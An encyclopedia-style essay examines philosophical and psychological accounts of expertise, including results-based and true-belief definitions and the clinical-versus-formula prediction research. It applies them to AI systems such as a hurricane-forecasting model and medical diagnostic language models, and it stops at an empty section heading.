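# What Expertise Is, and Whether Machines That Outperform Experts Have It

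## What it means to ask whether a machine is an expert

Expertise is competence in a subject or range of tasks that is high enough to give other people reason to rely on whoever has it. Physicians, accountants, violinists and chess masters are standard examples. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, in The Brains Blog's *Expertise*, traces research on the subject to the early 1970s and describes a field spread over philosophy, psychology, sociology, political science and neurology, with very little collaboration between them. Nearly all of that research was about people. AI systems now outperform human specialists at tasks that people used to take to a specialist. Scholars disagree about whether any of these systems is an expert, and much of the disagreement is about what an expert is rather than about the machines.

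### Agreement on the result, disagreement on the expert

The National Hurricane Center, the US government office that forecasts tropical cyclones, issues an official forecast of each storm's path and strength. Its specialists compare the output of many computer models, decide which best capture the storm, and blend them. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry for Local 10, compares those official forecasts with those of an AI model from Google DeepMind. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, from the start of the 2026 season to September 6, the AI model beat the specialists on track error, the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It had also beaten them at most lead times in 2025. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as theirs.

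In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, named the model among the best-performing forecasting aids. He also said that the specialist "becomes more important than ever", because an algorithm can show a probable track but does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's present structure. In Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Lowry called the model "the best performing computer model that we've ever seen", yet he too thinks the forecasters add something. Models can swing back and forth with every run, while the Center shifts its forecast gradually. It knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the AI model had the smallest track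 errors overall, but its forecasts jumped about. James Franklin, the former Center branch chief who compiled the figures, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

(The contest was also less clean than "machine against human" suggests. The Center's specialists had the AI model's output in front of them, and in 2026 the Center built it into some of the blended guidance they use. The official forecast lost to one of its own ingredients.)

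Much the same argument arose over a medical result in April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, had tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. A language model such as o1 is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer and act. Two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, and for more than four in five lists they said they could not tell. The version published in *Science*, which covered 76 patients, no longer had the word "superhuman" in its title. At triage, o1 identified the correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians.

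Specialists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* mostly praised the study. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the study's method "exemplary", but answered "No" when asked whether AI was ready to overtake emergency doctors. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist, said accurate diagnosis from written information was "only a small part of the job most doctors do".

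Philosophers are divided in a similar way, though over a different issue. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) grants that AI systems predict very accurately but denies that they can have genuine expertise, because expertise requires understanding. By contrast, Alvin Goldman, whose work set the terms of much of the philosophical debate, counts even Google's search algorithm as an expert, according to Watson's introductory essay *Expertise: What is an Expert?* (2018). More data on track errors would not resolve this disagreement.

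### Three questions

Someone who asks whether the hurricane model is an expert may be asking any of three things.

*Does the system perform as well as an expert?* Measurement can answer this once somebody has decided what to measure. The AI model has a lower average track error, but the Center's forecasts are steadier from one to the next. The Boston study scored lists of diagnoses, not examinations of patients or conversations with their families. Every such result holds for a particular score and task distribution, meaning the mix of easy, hard, common and rare cases in the test.

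Measurement alone cannot settle whether a machine has what makes a person an expert, because people can disagree about what that is. If expertise is only a matter of getting good results, then a system that matches experts' results is an expert. If it also requires something else, such as understanding, long training or standing in a profession, a system could match those results without being an expert. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) takes the second view. It accepts that AI systems solve problems by a process similar to the one human information seekers follow, but holds that this does not make a system an expert.

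*Should we defer to it?* Deference means believing or acting on a source's word in place of, or ahead of, your own judgement. Whether to defer depends on you as well as on the source. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes an expert from an epistemic authority, which is a source better placed than you to get a question right. On his account, authority is relative to another person, whereas an expert must meet an absolute threshold. A second-year medical student may be an authority for her neighbour without being an expert in anything. Two equally good cardiologists are both experts, but neither is an authority for the other.

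Authority also varies from question to question in a way expertise does not. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points out that whether a person has authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is. A cardiologist who guesses without looking at the scan is still an expert, but you have little reason to adopt her guess.

The three questions can therefore have different answers, and several people in this debate have deliberately separated them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts against an attack by another philosopher, Boisseau. They say the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to establish that AI is an expert, so the second question remains open. They add that AI may be a new sort of case, one that can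 be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The hurricane forecasters separate the questions differently. They accept that the model's tracks are better on average than their own, but they still do not publish its latest run as the forecast.

It rarely mattered that people treated these questions as one when they were asking about human beings. In *Experts*, a survey for a philosophical companion, Eder and Brössel treat a good track record as one of the strongest indicators of expertise. A human forecaster with a good record usually also has years of training, an understanding of how storms work and a position in a weather service, so anyone who has seen the record can fairly assume the rest. Much of the dispute about machines is over whether a good record supports the same assumptions about them.

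Another problem is how an outsider can tell who the experts are. Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* lists this separately from the questions of what an expert is and how much weight an expert's word deserves. Identifying an expert gets harder when the candidate is better than everyone available to check it.

### Kinds of expert

Philosophers usually sort experts into two kinds. Cognitive experts, such as physicists and historians, have expertise in making competent judgements. Performative experts have expertise in doing something well. Goldman's examples of performative experts, which Eder and Brössel quote, are violinists, billiards players and textile designers.

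This draws on an older contrast between knowing that and knowing how, which Gilbert Ryle made famous in the 1940s. Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as that warm seawater feeds hurricanes. Knowing how is ability, such as being able to ride a bicycle or play the violin. A person can recite a whole violin manual and still play badly, while a superb violinist may not be able to explain much of what she does.

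Nobody claims the line is sharp. A surgeon needs both knowledge of anatomy and skilled hands. Watson's essay adds experts whose skill is largely perceptual, such as a radiologist who reads an X-ray at a glance or a distiller who tastes differences in whiskey that others miss. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson blurs the line further by arguing, as Watson reports in *Expertise and Cognition*, that even in highly intellectual fields the relevant knowledge comes only through training for performance.

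Most of the AI systems in this debate produce judgements, so people compare them with cognitive experts. This comparison doesn't settle how to describe what a system has. The hurricane model outputs tracks and wind speeds, but it contains no list of statements about the atmosphere that a meteorologist could check. One could say it has knowledge of storms, or an ability to predict them, or decline to use either description.

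### Relative to a domain and a time

Describing someone as an expert is incomplete without a domain, the subject or range of tasks in which the person is expert. Domains are easy to draw too wide, as hurricane forecasts show. In 2025 the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's. But Lowry reports that the European model's predictions of storm strength were worse than a simple climatology, a forecast based only on what storms have done in the past. "Hurricane forecasting" serves well enough as a single domain for people, because a human forecaster this good at predicting tracks and this bad at predicting strength would be unusual.

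Whether a person or machine is an expert also depends on the time in question. People gain and lose expertise, and Watson cites evidence that some physicians and nurses get worse with experience. Software can change faster. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that, in tests on the 2025 storms, cut its model's error in storm strength by two-thirds.

The standard for expertise also changes over time. Swimming that was at the highest level at the 1968 Olympics no longer was in 2016. Eder and Brössel note that Newton's achievements made him an expert in his own day but might not be enough when compared with those of physicists now. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and equates the gain with about a decade of meteorological progress. If an expert has to be good by current standards, a forecaster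 can fall below the standard without getting any worse at forecasting.

### The kinds of AI system

The systems discussed in arguments about machine expertise work differently, so an argument that applies to one may not apply to another.

Rule-based expert systems date from the 1960s and 1970s. Programmers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they said as if-then rules, and had the program chain the rules together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics in this way. The name "expert system" describes a technique and settles nothing about expertise. A person could read every rule, and Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, builds an argument on that fact. If a complete set of readable rules could capture everything a language model does, the rules would amount to an expert system; expert systems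 have always proved weaker than language models; so whatever language models can do beyond them lies outside such rules. (The argument leans on the expert systems that people managed to build, which is a smaller class than all the rule sets there could be.)

Games are convenient for comparing machines with experts because nobody disputes who won. Game-playing programs look ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach. Engineers tuned the scoring of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with help from grandmasters. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules and learned its scoring by playing against itself.

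A diagnostic classifier takes an input such as an X-ray and returns a label or a probability. Engineers show it many examples that people have already labelled and adjust it until its answers match the labels. It does only that task. DeepMind's weather model also learns patterns from large datasets, but it returns a forecast, with up to 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. DeepMind did not build it specifically for hurricanes, and the same model forecasts everyday weather.

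Language models have no single task. OpenAI did not build o1 as a medical system, and later models of the same general kind proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026. This breadth makes it harder to decide which domain to test them in.

Agents are language models that work in steps. The model takes an action, such as a search or a request for a test result, and its next action depends on what comes back. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes an example from October 2026, a Microsoft tool that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. The tool was more than twice as accurate on complex cases as general physicians, who would normally send many such patients to a specialist. If an agent does have expertise, it is unclear whether the expert is the underlying model or the whole arrangement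 of model, tools and instructions.

### Six notions of expertise

No definition of "expert" is widely accepted, as Eder and Brössel report, and some philosophers doubt that there is one to be had. The proposals in the literature centre on six notions:

- Better results: an expert performs far better than most at the tasks of the domain. Ericsson and Neil Charness set the bar at the top 1%.
- True beliefs: an expert has enough true beliefs about the domain, and few enough false ones. This is Goldman's view in outline.
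- Understanding: an expert grasps how the facts of the domain depend on and explain one another, beyond knowing each of them.
- Practised skill: an expert has an ability that comes from long training, with feedback and correction.
- Membership of a community: an expert has learned, among specialists, to speak their language and perhaps to do their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed this idea.
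- A social role: an expert is someone who serves, or is fit to serve, people who need help with questions or tasks they cannot manage alone.

Few writers rely on only one of these. Goldman requires an expert to have true beliefs and the capacity to form true answers to new questions in the domain. *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (2018) criticizes the debate for repeatedly reducing expertise either to a person's competences or to a role that others ascribe to them, and argues that the two are inseparable.

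## Expertise as better results

On the simplest account, expertise depends only on what a person achieves. The psychologist Fernand Gobet (2018), in *The Future of Expertise*, defines an expert as somebody whose results are "vastly superior to those obtained by the majority of the population". He calls this performance-based expertise and contrasts it with reputation-based expertise, which rests on diplomas, certificates or renown, and which some people have without being good at the task. The standard depends on the comparison group. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, note that somebody who meets the same definition when compared with grandmasters instead of the general public is a "super-expert".

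K. Anders Ericsson (2006) gives a stricter definition in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, requiring reproducibly superior performance on tasks representative of the field. The person must be able to repeat the performance on demand under controlled conditions, and the tasks must capture what the field is about. Researchers test chess players by showing them all the same positions from masters' games and asking for the best move. They record musicians playing a piece and then ask them to repeat it exactly. Experts' two versions differ from each other much less than weaker players' do.

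### The argument for machine experts

This definition gives the shortest argument that machines can be experts:

1. Whatever reliably gets far better results than most people at the tasks of a domain is an expert in that domain.
2. Some machines reliably get far better results than most people at the tasks of some domains.
3. So some machines are experts in those domains.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The second premise is very hard to reject because it requires only that a machine beat most people, and most people are very bad at most specialist tasks. Waters and Gobet report that chess programs that run on a phone are now so strong that top grandmasters have stopped playing matches against them. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about four hours of training to beat other strong programs. The hurricane model does much more than the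 premise requires, since its track errors are smaller than the specialists'.

That leaves the first premise. Gobet doesn't restrict expertise to people, although his definition uses the word "somebody". In their chapter, he and Waters refer to "machine experts" and credit AlphaZero with "superhuman expertise". In *The Expertise Level*, the computer scientist Ron Fulbright (2022) quotes the same definition but asks whether a machine that produces an expert's results really is an expert. He connects this question with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about understanding. Superior results are only one of his eight basic requirements for an expert, which also include learning about the domain and perceiving the situation at hand.

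### Luck, calculators and thermometers

Suppose 10,000 investors each have an even chance, by luck alone, of beating the market in any given year. After ten years, about ten of them will have beaten it every year. Their results will be much better than most investors', even though they know nothing the others don't.

Real markets look much like this. Gobet cites evidence that investors cannot predict the stock market better than chance, and Hattie and Yates describe individual brokers as having good years and bad years with very little continuity between them. They hold that expertise by definition means superior performance repeated over time. Repetition alone isn't quite enough, because the ten lucky investors also repeated their success nine times, so the test is to pick out the winners and then see how they do afterwards.

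Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe a case where researchers did this. Their Good Judgment Project entered a contest, sponsored by the US intelligence community, to forecast political and economic events. Each year they took the top 2% of their forecasters and put them into elite teams. Some experts they consulted expected these "superforecasters" to fall back toward the average, as lucky winners would. They didn't fall back. (The elite label and the good company may have helped them, and the researchers say they still need to test for that.)

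The word "reliably" makes the first premise a claim about how a performer would handle the next case, whereas a record covers only past cases. So even under the results-based definition, expertise is an ability, and results are evidence of it. This doesn't put machines at a disadvantage, since it is usually far easier to run a program on a thousand new cases than to persuade a surgeon to take as many tests.

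The pocket calculator is a harder case. In 1894 the psychologist Alfred Binet studied people who could do remarkable sums in their heads, and Gobet counts this as early research on expertise. A calculator always beats them at multiplication. If their results made them experts, the calculator's results should make it one too.

By Ericsson's demand for representative tasks, a calculator is not an expert in accountancy, because it can't decide which sums a problem calls for. But multiplication is also a domain, and there the sums are the whole job. The objection that a calculator only follows a fixed procedure may be a good one, but it concerns how the calculator gets its results, so anyone who makes it has given up the idea that only results count.

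The thermometer is an even bigger problem for this view. It measures air temperature more accurately than nearly anyone can by feel, yet nobody wants to call it an expert on temperature. You could exclude it by requiring that a domain be something people can become experts in, but this looks ad hoc. A machine that was superb at a task no human had ever mastered would then not be an expert because humans were bad at the task, which seems like the wrong reason.

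Someone who holds the first premise strictly should probably accept both devices as very narrow experts. But then "expert" means little more than "source that is reliably much better than most people". That is still useful to know, but it is less than people usually assume when they hear that somebody is an expert.

In the last hard case, the problem is reversed. A scholar has studied military coups for thirty years and knows more about them than anyone alive, but she predicts them hardly better than a coin toss, because nobody can do better. Measured by her predictions, she is not an expert. This verdict is clearly right for a pure game of chance. Waters and Gobet use the example of roulette, where practice is unlimited and feedback is instant, but there is still nothing to learn. The verdict is harder to accept about a scholar of coups, and many professionals turn out to be in something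 like her position.

### Professionals against formulas

Psychologists have compared professional judgement with simple formulas for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

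In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions about students with those of an equation that used only school grades and an aptitude test score. The counsellors also had other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl made the issue famous with a book in 1954. By then about 20 studies had compared formulas with informal judgement, and informal judgement had not clearly done better in any of them. Of 136 studies that Grove and Meehl discuss, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the professional. To count as favouring one side, a study had to show a gap about as big as that between 60% and 50% correct. In most of the studies the professionals had more information than the formula used, and in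 none did they have less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports that the formulas had an average advantage of about 10% in accuracy. The professionals' experience made no difference to this, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the material included a clinical interview.

The advantage is consistent but not large. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports an average of 0.12 standard deviations from one wide survey and describes it as small. Much of the research is also old. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined reviews of one branch of it, risk assessment, and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89% had serious flaws. Many had used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for a professional's judgement. The researchers therefore called for a new review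 limited to direct comparisons. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) carried one out in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, covering 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of whether somebody would offend. The structured tools were again more accurate, including after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies.

These results don't by themselves show that the professionals fail Gobet's test, because his definition compares an expert with most people, and these studies compare professionals with a formula. A professional can do worse than a formula and still do far better than most people. The formulas are often not very accurate either. In a hiring study that Waters and Gobet describe, the predictions of doctoral-level psychologists had a correlation of .15 with the employees' later job ratings, and those of a regression equation had a correlation of .32.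 The psychologists' predictions therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the equation's for about 10%. It would be odd to call the equation an expert judge of character when it accounted for so little, even though it outperformed the psychologists.

Evidence that professionals do no better than people with much less training or experience does count against them. In *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, Camerer and Johnson (1991) ask how experts can know so much and predict so badly. They define experts by experience and credentials, so an expert can predict badly without contradiction. Training improved performance, but further years on the job often didn't. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of their chapter, professionals outperform novices but not graduate students in some kinds of clinical assessment. Full-time radiologists were no better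 than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

Their explanation is that experts favour rules in which one fact matters only in combination with another, such as "consider the applicant if her grades *and* her test scores are good". Such rules are easy to apply and easy to turn into a story about causes. They are also very flexible. Six facts about a person can form fifteen pairs, so an expert can nearly always find some combination that accounts for a case after the event, but the same combination may not fit the next person. An equation that just adds up the facts doesn't provide a causal story, but it treats every case in the same way.

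Ericsson collects further examples. Wine experts who cannot see the label describe and distinguish wines only slightly better than regular drinkers do. Experienced programmers do not always beat computer science students at programming tasks, and clinical psychologists' years of training and practice bear no relation to their success in treating patients. (Wine experts lose to a formula as well. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe one that uses a vintage's age and its weather to predict the auction price of mature red Bordeaux, and does so better than the tasters.)

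### Forecasts of politics and society

The best-known study of experts who predict badly is the one the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as economic growth and the stability of governments. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength, and the specialist divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see which outcomes occurred.

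He then scored the specialists on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events that a person calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the person gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. On these scores, the specialists barely beat a rule that gave three possible outcomes equal probability, and they did worse than a rule that predicted whatever had been happening recently would continue. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events to which the specialists gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered certain did not.

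The specialists did far better than the Berkeley undergraduates Tetlock also tested, although people often retell his study as proof that experts are no better than anyone else. Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions were hard and the possible answers few, so the test could reveal little of people's ignorance. For example, nobody could wrongly predict growth of a million per cent, because that was not an option. Tetlock and colleagues also say that the study did nothing to encourage people's best work, because it had no public winners and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

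The specialists did no better in their own fields than outside them, which is harder to explain away. If a scholar of Russia forecasts Russian politics no better than a scholar of Brazil does, her years of studying Russia have not improved her forecasts, whatever else they gave her.

Later studies point the same way. In one that Waters and Gobet summarize, teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction. They were no more accurate than simple extrapolations or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, though scientists who had published on a topic forecast it slightly better. In another, 213 academic economists predicted how hard people would work at a task under 15 different incentives, after seeing the results of three others. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that a line drawn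 through those three results, on the assumption that participants care only about what they expect to earn per point, predicted effort at least as well as the economists did.

### Where professionals do well

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that two groups of researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the material stays the same, and found that they performed very well. Shanteau attributes much of this difference to the task. Professionals tend to perform well when they make decisions about things, face similar problems repeatedly, and find out whether they were right. They tend to perform badly when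 they judge behaviour and get little feedback.

Weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are well calibrated in their own domains. The weather keeps changing, but a forecaster who predicts tomorrow's weather finds out the next day whether she was right.

Even within one profession, whether experts perform better depends on the task. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge handbook of expertise* gives medical specialists as a standard example of superior performance, since they are far more likely than advanced medical students to diagnose a disease correctly. Camerer and Johnson's radiologists did no better than such students at finding lung lesions. Both findings can be right because the tasks differ. Likewise, a clinical psychologist may be skilled at therapy, where she sees at once how the patient responds, but poor at predicting which patients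 will benefit, since she may never learn how they fared.

### What to do about the experts who fail

Someone who defines experts by their results can keep the definition and say that many people with doctorates, licences and long careers are not experts, at least in the tasks at which they fail. Or she can call them experts anyway and accept that expertise is more than good results.

Gobet takes the first way with little difficulty, since he can say that these people have expertise by reputation only. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give a good reason to agree with him. An astrologer can reason consistently, even eloquently, from the planets to a person's love life. If careful reasoning and the respect of one's peers were enough for expertise, astrologers admired by other astrologers would be experts too.

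But the scholar of coups differs from an astrologer in that much of what she believes is true, and she can explain a coup after it has happened. Waters and Gobet say that people value experts in political science mostly for such explanations, and seldom for successful predictions. They add that social scientists do many things besides forecasting, such as designing experiments and analysing data, and may be very good at them. We could save the definition by counting a good explanation as a result, but then somebody has to judge which explanations are good. Explanations have no objective score, so the judges will normally be other scholars of coups, and we needed the definition to tell us whether those scholars are experts.

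If accredited people can be experts without good results, then good results are not *necessary* for expertise. That does not refute the argument for machine experts, whose first premise is only that good results are *sufficient*. You could accept a scholar as an expert for what she understands and a chess program as an expert for how it plays. A counterexample to the premise would have to be something that gets excellent results but is clearly not an expert, and the candidates are the calculator and the thermometer.

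### Better at which cases?

The argument has a different weakness: which of two performers gets better results can depend on the task distribution. Imagine a machine and a specialist who both diagnose patients. The machine is right in 99% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. The specialist is right in 95% of common cases and 80% of rare ones. If *r* is the share of rare cases, their overall scores are:

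- machine: 0.99(1 − *r*) + 0.20*r* = 0.99 − 0.79*r*
- specialist: 0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.80*r* = 0.95 − 0.15*r*

The machine scores higher when 0.04 is greater than 0.64*r*, which means whenever rare cases make up less than 6.25% of the total.

| Share of rare cases | Machine | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| 6.25% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 91.1% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 75.3% | 90.5% |

Neither of them improves or gets worse from one row to the next. A family doctor's waiting room might resemble the first row, and a clinic where other doctors send their puzzling patients might resemble the last. So the machine can be the better diagnostician in one of these places and clearly the worse one in the other.

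A count of right answers also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients are rare cases, and the machine makes 258 mistakes while the specialist makes 530. The machine looks about twice as good, but 160 of its mistakes are missed rare cases, compared with 40 of the specialist's. If missing a rare case does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as missing a common one, the specialist does less harm overall.

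Real comparisons have the same problem. The parole psychiatrists in 1928 could leave cases undecided, while Burgess's count had to deal with every one. Grove and Meehl left some later studies out of their total because the professionals could skip doubtful cases, which gave them an easier set. Caplan makes the opposite complaint about Tetlock, that his set had too few easy questions for the specialists to show what they knew.

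Which of the two diagnosticians you should consult depends on the mix of cases your own case comes from and the harm each kind of mistake would do to you. This favours the machine for a routine complaint and the specialist for an illness that has already baffled two doctors. Most people would probably call the specialist the better expert, since a competent junior doctor also gets most common cases right and we turn to experts largely for the cases that defeat everyone else. But this preference doesn't come from the definition, which doesn't give hard cases extra weight.

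If someone could recognise rare cases before they were diagnosed, those cases could go to the specialist and the common ones to the machine, which would avoid the choice between the two. With 2% rare cases, the pair would be right 98.6% of the time, which is better than either alone. However, neither the machine's score nor the specialist's measures the ability to recognise rare cases before diagnosis.

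## Expertise as a store of true beliefs

The scholar who can't predict coups still knows a great deal about them, and some philosophers think this knowledge makes her an expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) gives the best-known of these truth-based accounts. He defines an expert as someone with a large store of true beliefs about a domain and the skill to use them to answer new questions in it.

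Watson criticizes such accounts but sees two reasons for their appeal. The accounts explain why an expert's word should carry more weight than a casual suggestion. They also make expertise objective, so climate sceptics can't become experts just by calling each other experts.

### More truths and fewer errors

The simplest truth-based definition is that an expert has more true beliefs about the domain than most people. Grundmann objects that a gullible person could meet this definition. Someone who believes everything she reads about cancer will pick up many falsehoods, but also some truths that a more careful reader would have doubted. To exclude her, we have to count false beliefs too. Goldman's first formula is that experts have more true beliefs "and/or" fewer false ones than the vast majority of people.

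The "and/or" causes trouble on either reading. If having fewer false beliefs is enough to make someone an expert, the wrong people can qualify. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, describes a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical experiments. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it probably have several, yet we would ask the oncologists about it. If an expert must have fewer false beliefs than most people, the oncologists aren't experts, because most people have never thought about the drug and so have no false beliefs about it.

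Some invented numbers show what has gone wrong:

| Person | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| Gullible reader | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Typical person | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Cautious herbalist | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Only the oncologist does well on both the number of true beliefs and the ratio of true to false ones. The gullible reader has the most true beliefs, and the herbalist has the best ratio. According to Croce, Goldman later allowed that a high ratio might be the better requirement. Grundmann's repaired version requires the ability to form many beliefs about the domain reliably, which covers both number and ratio.

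(Counting beliefs is harder than the table suggests. Anyone who believes that Everest is over 8,800 metres high presumably also believes that it is over 8,000 metres, over 8,001 metres, and so on. Eder and Brössel ask how much of all the possible knowledge about physics a person would need in order to be an expert, and nobody has a good answer.)

### How much better, and better than whom?

Knowing more than most people is a weak requirement for expertise. Eder and Brössel point out that about 49% of the population could count as experts on cooking, since anyone who knows slightly more about it than the median person knows more than most. Goldman's requirement that experts know more than "the vast majority" helps, but not enough. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, notes that an undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people, because most people never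 took one.

Fileva considers raising the bar to the 99.99th percentile, but even ranking first may not be enough. Democritus, the ancient Greek philosopher who held that matter consists of atoms, may have had more true beliefs about matter than anyone else alive, and Fileva doubts that this made him an expert on its composition. Goldman makes the same point with Jones, who lives among people with many false beliefs and avoids only a few of those beliefs. Goldman therefore also requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs, however little everyone else knows. He admits that this threshold is very vague.

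The philosopher David Coady thinks an expert only needs to know more about a subject than most people in their community. Croce illustrates this view with Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She can correct the others' mistakes, so for Coady she is an expert in that community. It seems more natural to call her an epistemic authority for her neighbours and to keep "expert" for people who know more than an introductory textbook covers.

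Once there is a threshold, the comparison with other people may be unnecessary. Eder and Brössel report a case of Watson's in which all the laypeople in a domain die. Suppose only 1,000 volcanologists survive. Most of them no longer know more about volcanoes than most living people, so the comparison implies that they have stopped being experts, although none of them has forgotten anything. This seems clearly wrong. Grundmann would resist dropping the comparison, since he thinks it is part of the meaning of "expert" that not everyone can be one at the same task. We could keep some of that idea by comparing what the volcanologists know with what people know without training, whether or not any untrained people are still alive.

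The threshold has its own problem, because it could rule out scientists of the past. Watson points out that we regard Copernicus, Kepler and Newton as experts, though physicists now think a substantial portion of their beliefs were false. Calling Newton an expert only for his own day works for the comparison, because he knew more than his contemporaries, but it doesn't help him meet an absolute threshold. The truths of physics haven't changed since then, so if his beliefs fall short today, they fell short then too. And if physicists two centuries from now reject today's physics, today's physicists may turn out not to be experts either.

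Goldman accepts that we may have to wait centuries to learn whether somebody was an expert. In *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach*, Ferreira Filho quotes his remark that "Such is life" and adds that defining experts is a different task from identifying them. Ferreira Filho suggests reading the truth-based account as an ideal rather than as a description of the people we now call experts. This protects the definition, but it means that Newton doesn't count as an expert.

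A better reply, I​ would suggest to anyone defending Goldman, is to count beliefs that are nearly true.

  

A definition of expertise as a store of true beliefs can also count beliefs that are nearly true. Newton's law of gravitation isn't exactly right, but it gives the positions of the planets with tiny errors. Even Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe, could work out roughly where Mars would appear. Grundmann wants a definition on which Ptolemy was an expert in his time but Franz Gall, who tried to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, never was. Counting near-truths gives that result, since Gall's beliefs about skulls and character weren't even close to true. But it's hard to say how close to the truth a belief must be to count.

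### Old answers and new questions

Someone who memorises a medical encyclopedia has very few false beliefs about medicine and far more true ones than nearly everyone, enough to pass any sensible threshold. But she may have no idea whether two drugs covered in separate articles are safe to take together.

Croce describes a similar case. Denny, a ski instructor with a remarkable memory, wants to help his brother pass a physiology exam. A computer will choose 100 multiple-choice questions from a list of 10,000 that every candidate has received in advance. Denny memorises all 10,000 with their answers and secretly helps his brother during the exam. He gets five wrong on purpose to avoid suspicion, so his brother scores 95%. Denny is plainly not an expert in physiology.

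Croce argues that Denny is not an expert because he lacks understanding. He is criticizing a later version of Goldman's account, which defines experts by the help they can give to laypeople. The 2001 version excludes Denny for a different reason. It requires experts to be able to form true beliefs in answer to new questions, and Denny could not answer question 10,001.

But this clause is too broad, because Goldman lets an expert find the answer by using "some external apparatus or data-banks". Grundmann imagines Max, who can't do any advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers all his questions immediately. Max can therefore form true beliefs about almost any new question in mathematics, which Grundmann considers a decisive counterexample. Requiring knowledge instead of true belief doesn't help, because Max can gain knowledge by asking someone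 who knows.

Fileva responds by requiring that experts be able to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's word. A coffee connoisseur must be able to judge a batch by tasting it, and a pathologist must be able to examine tissue for signs of disease. Experts can still rely heavily on others, as a cardiologist does when she takes most of what she believes about drug trials from the people who ran them. Grundmann goes further and defines experts by how much evidence they have and how well they reason from it, rather than by their true beliefs.

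### Applying the clauses to language models

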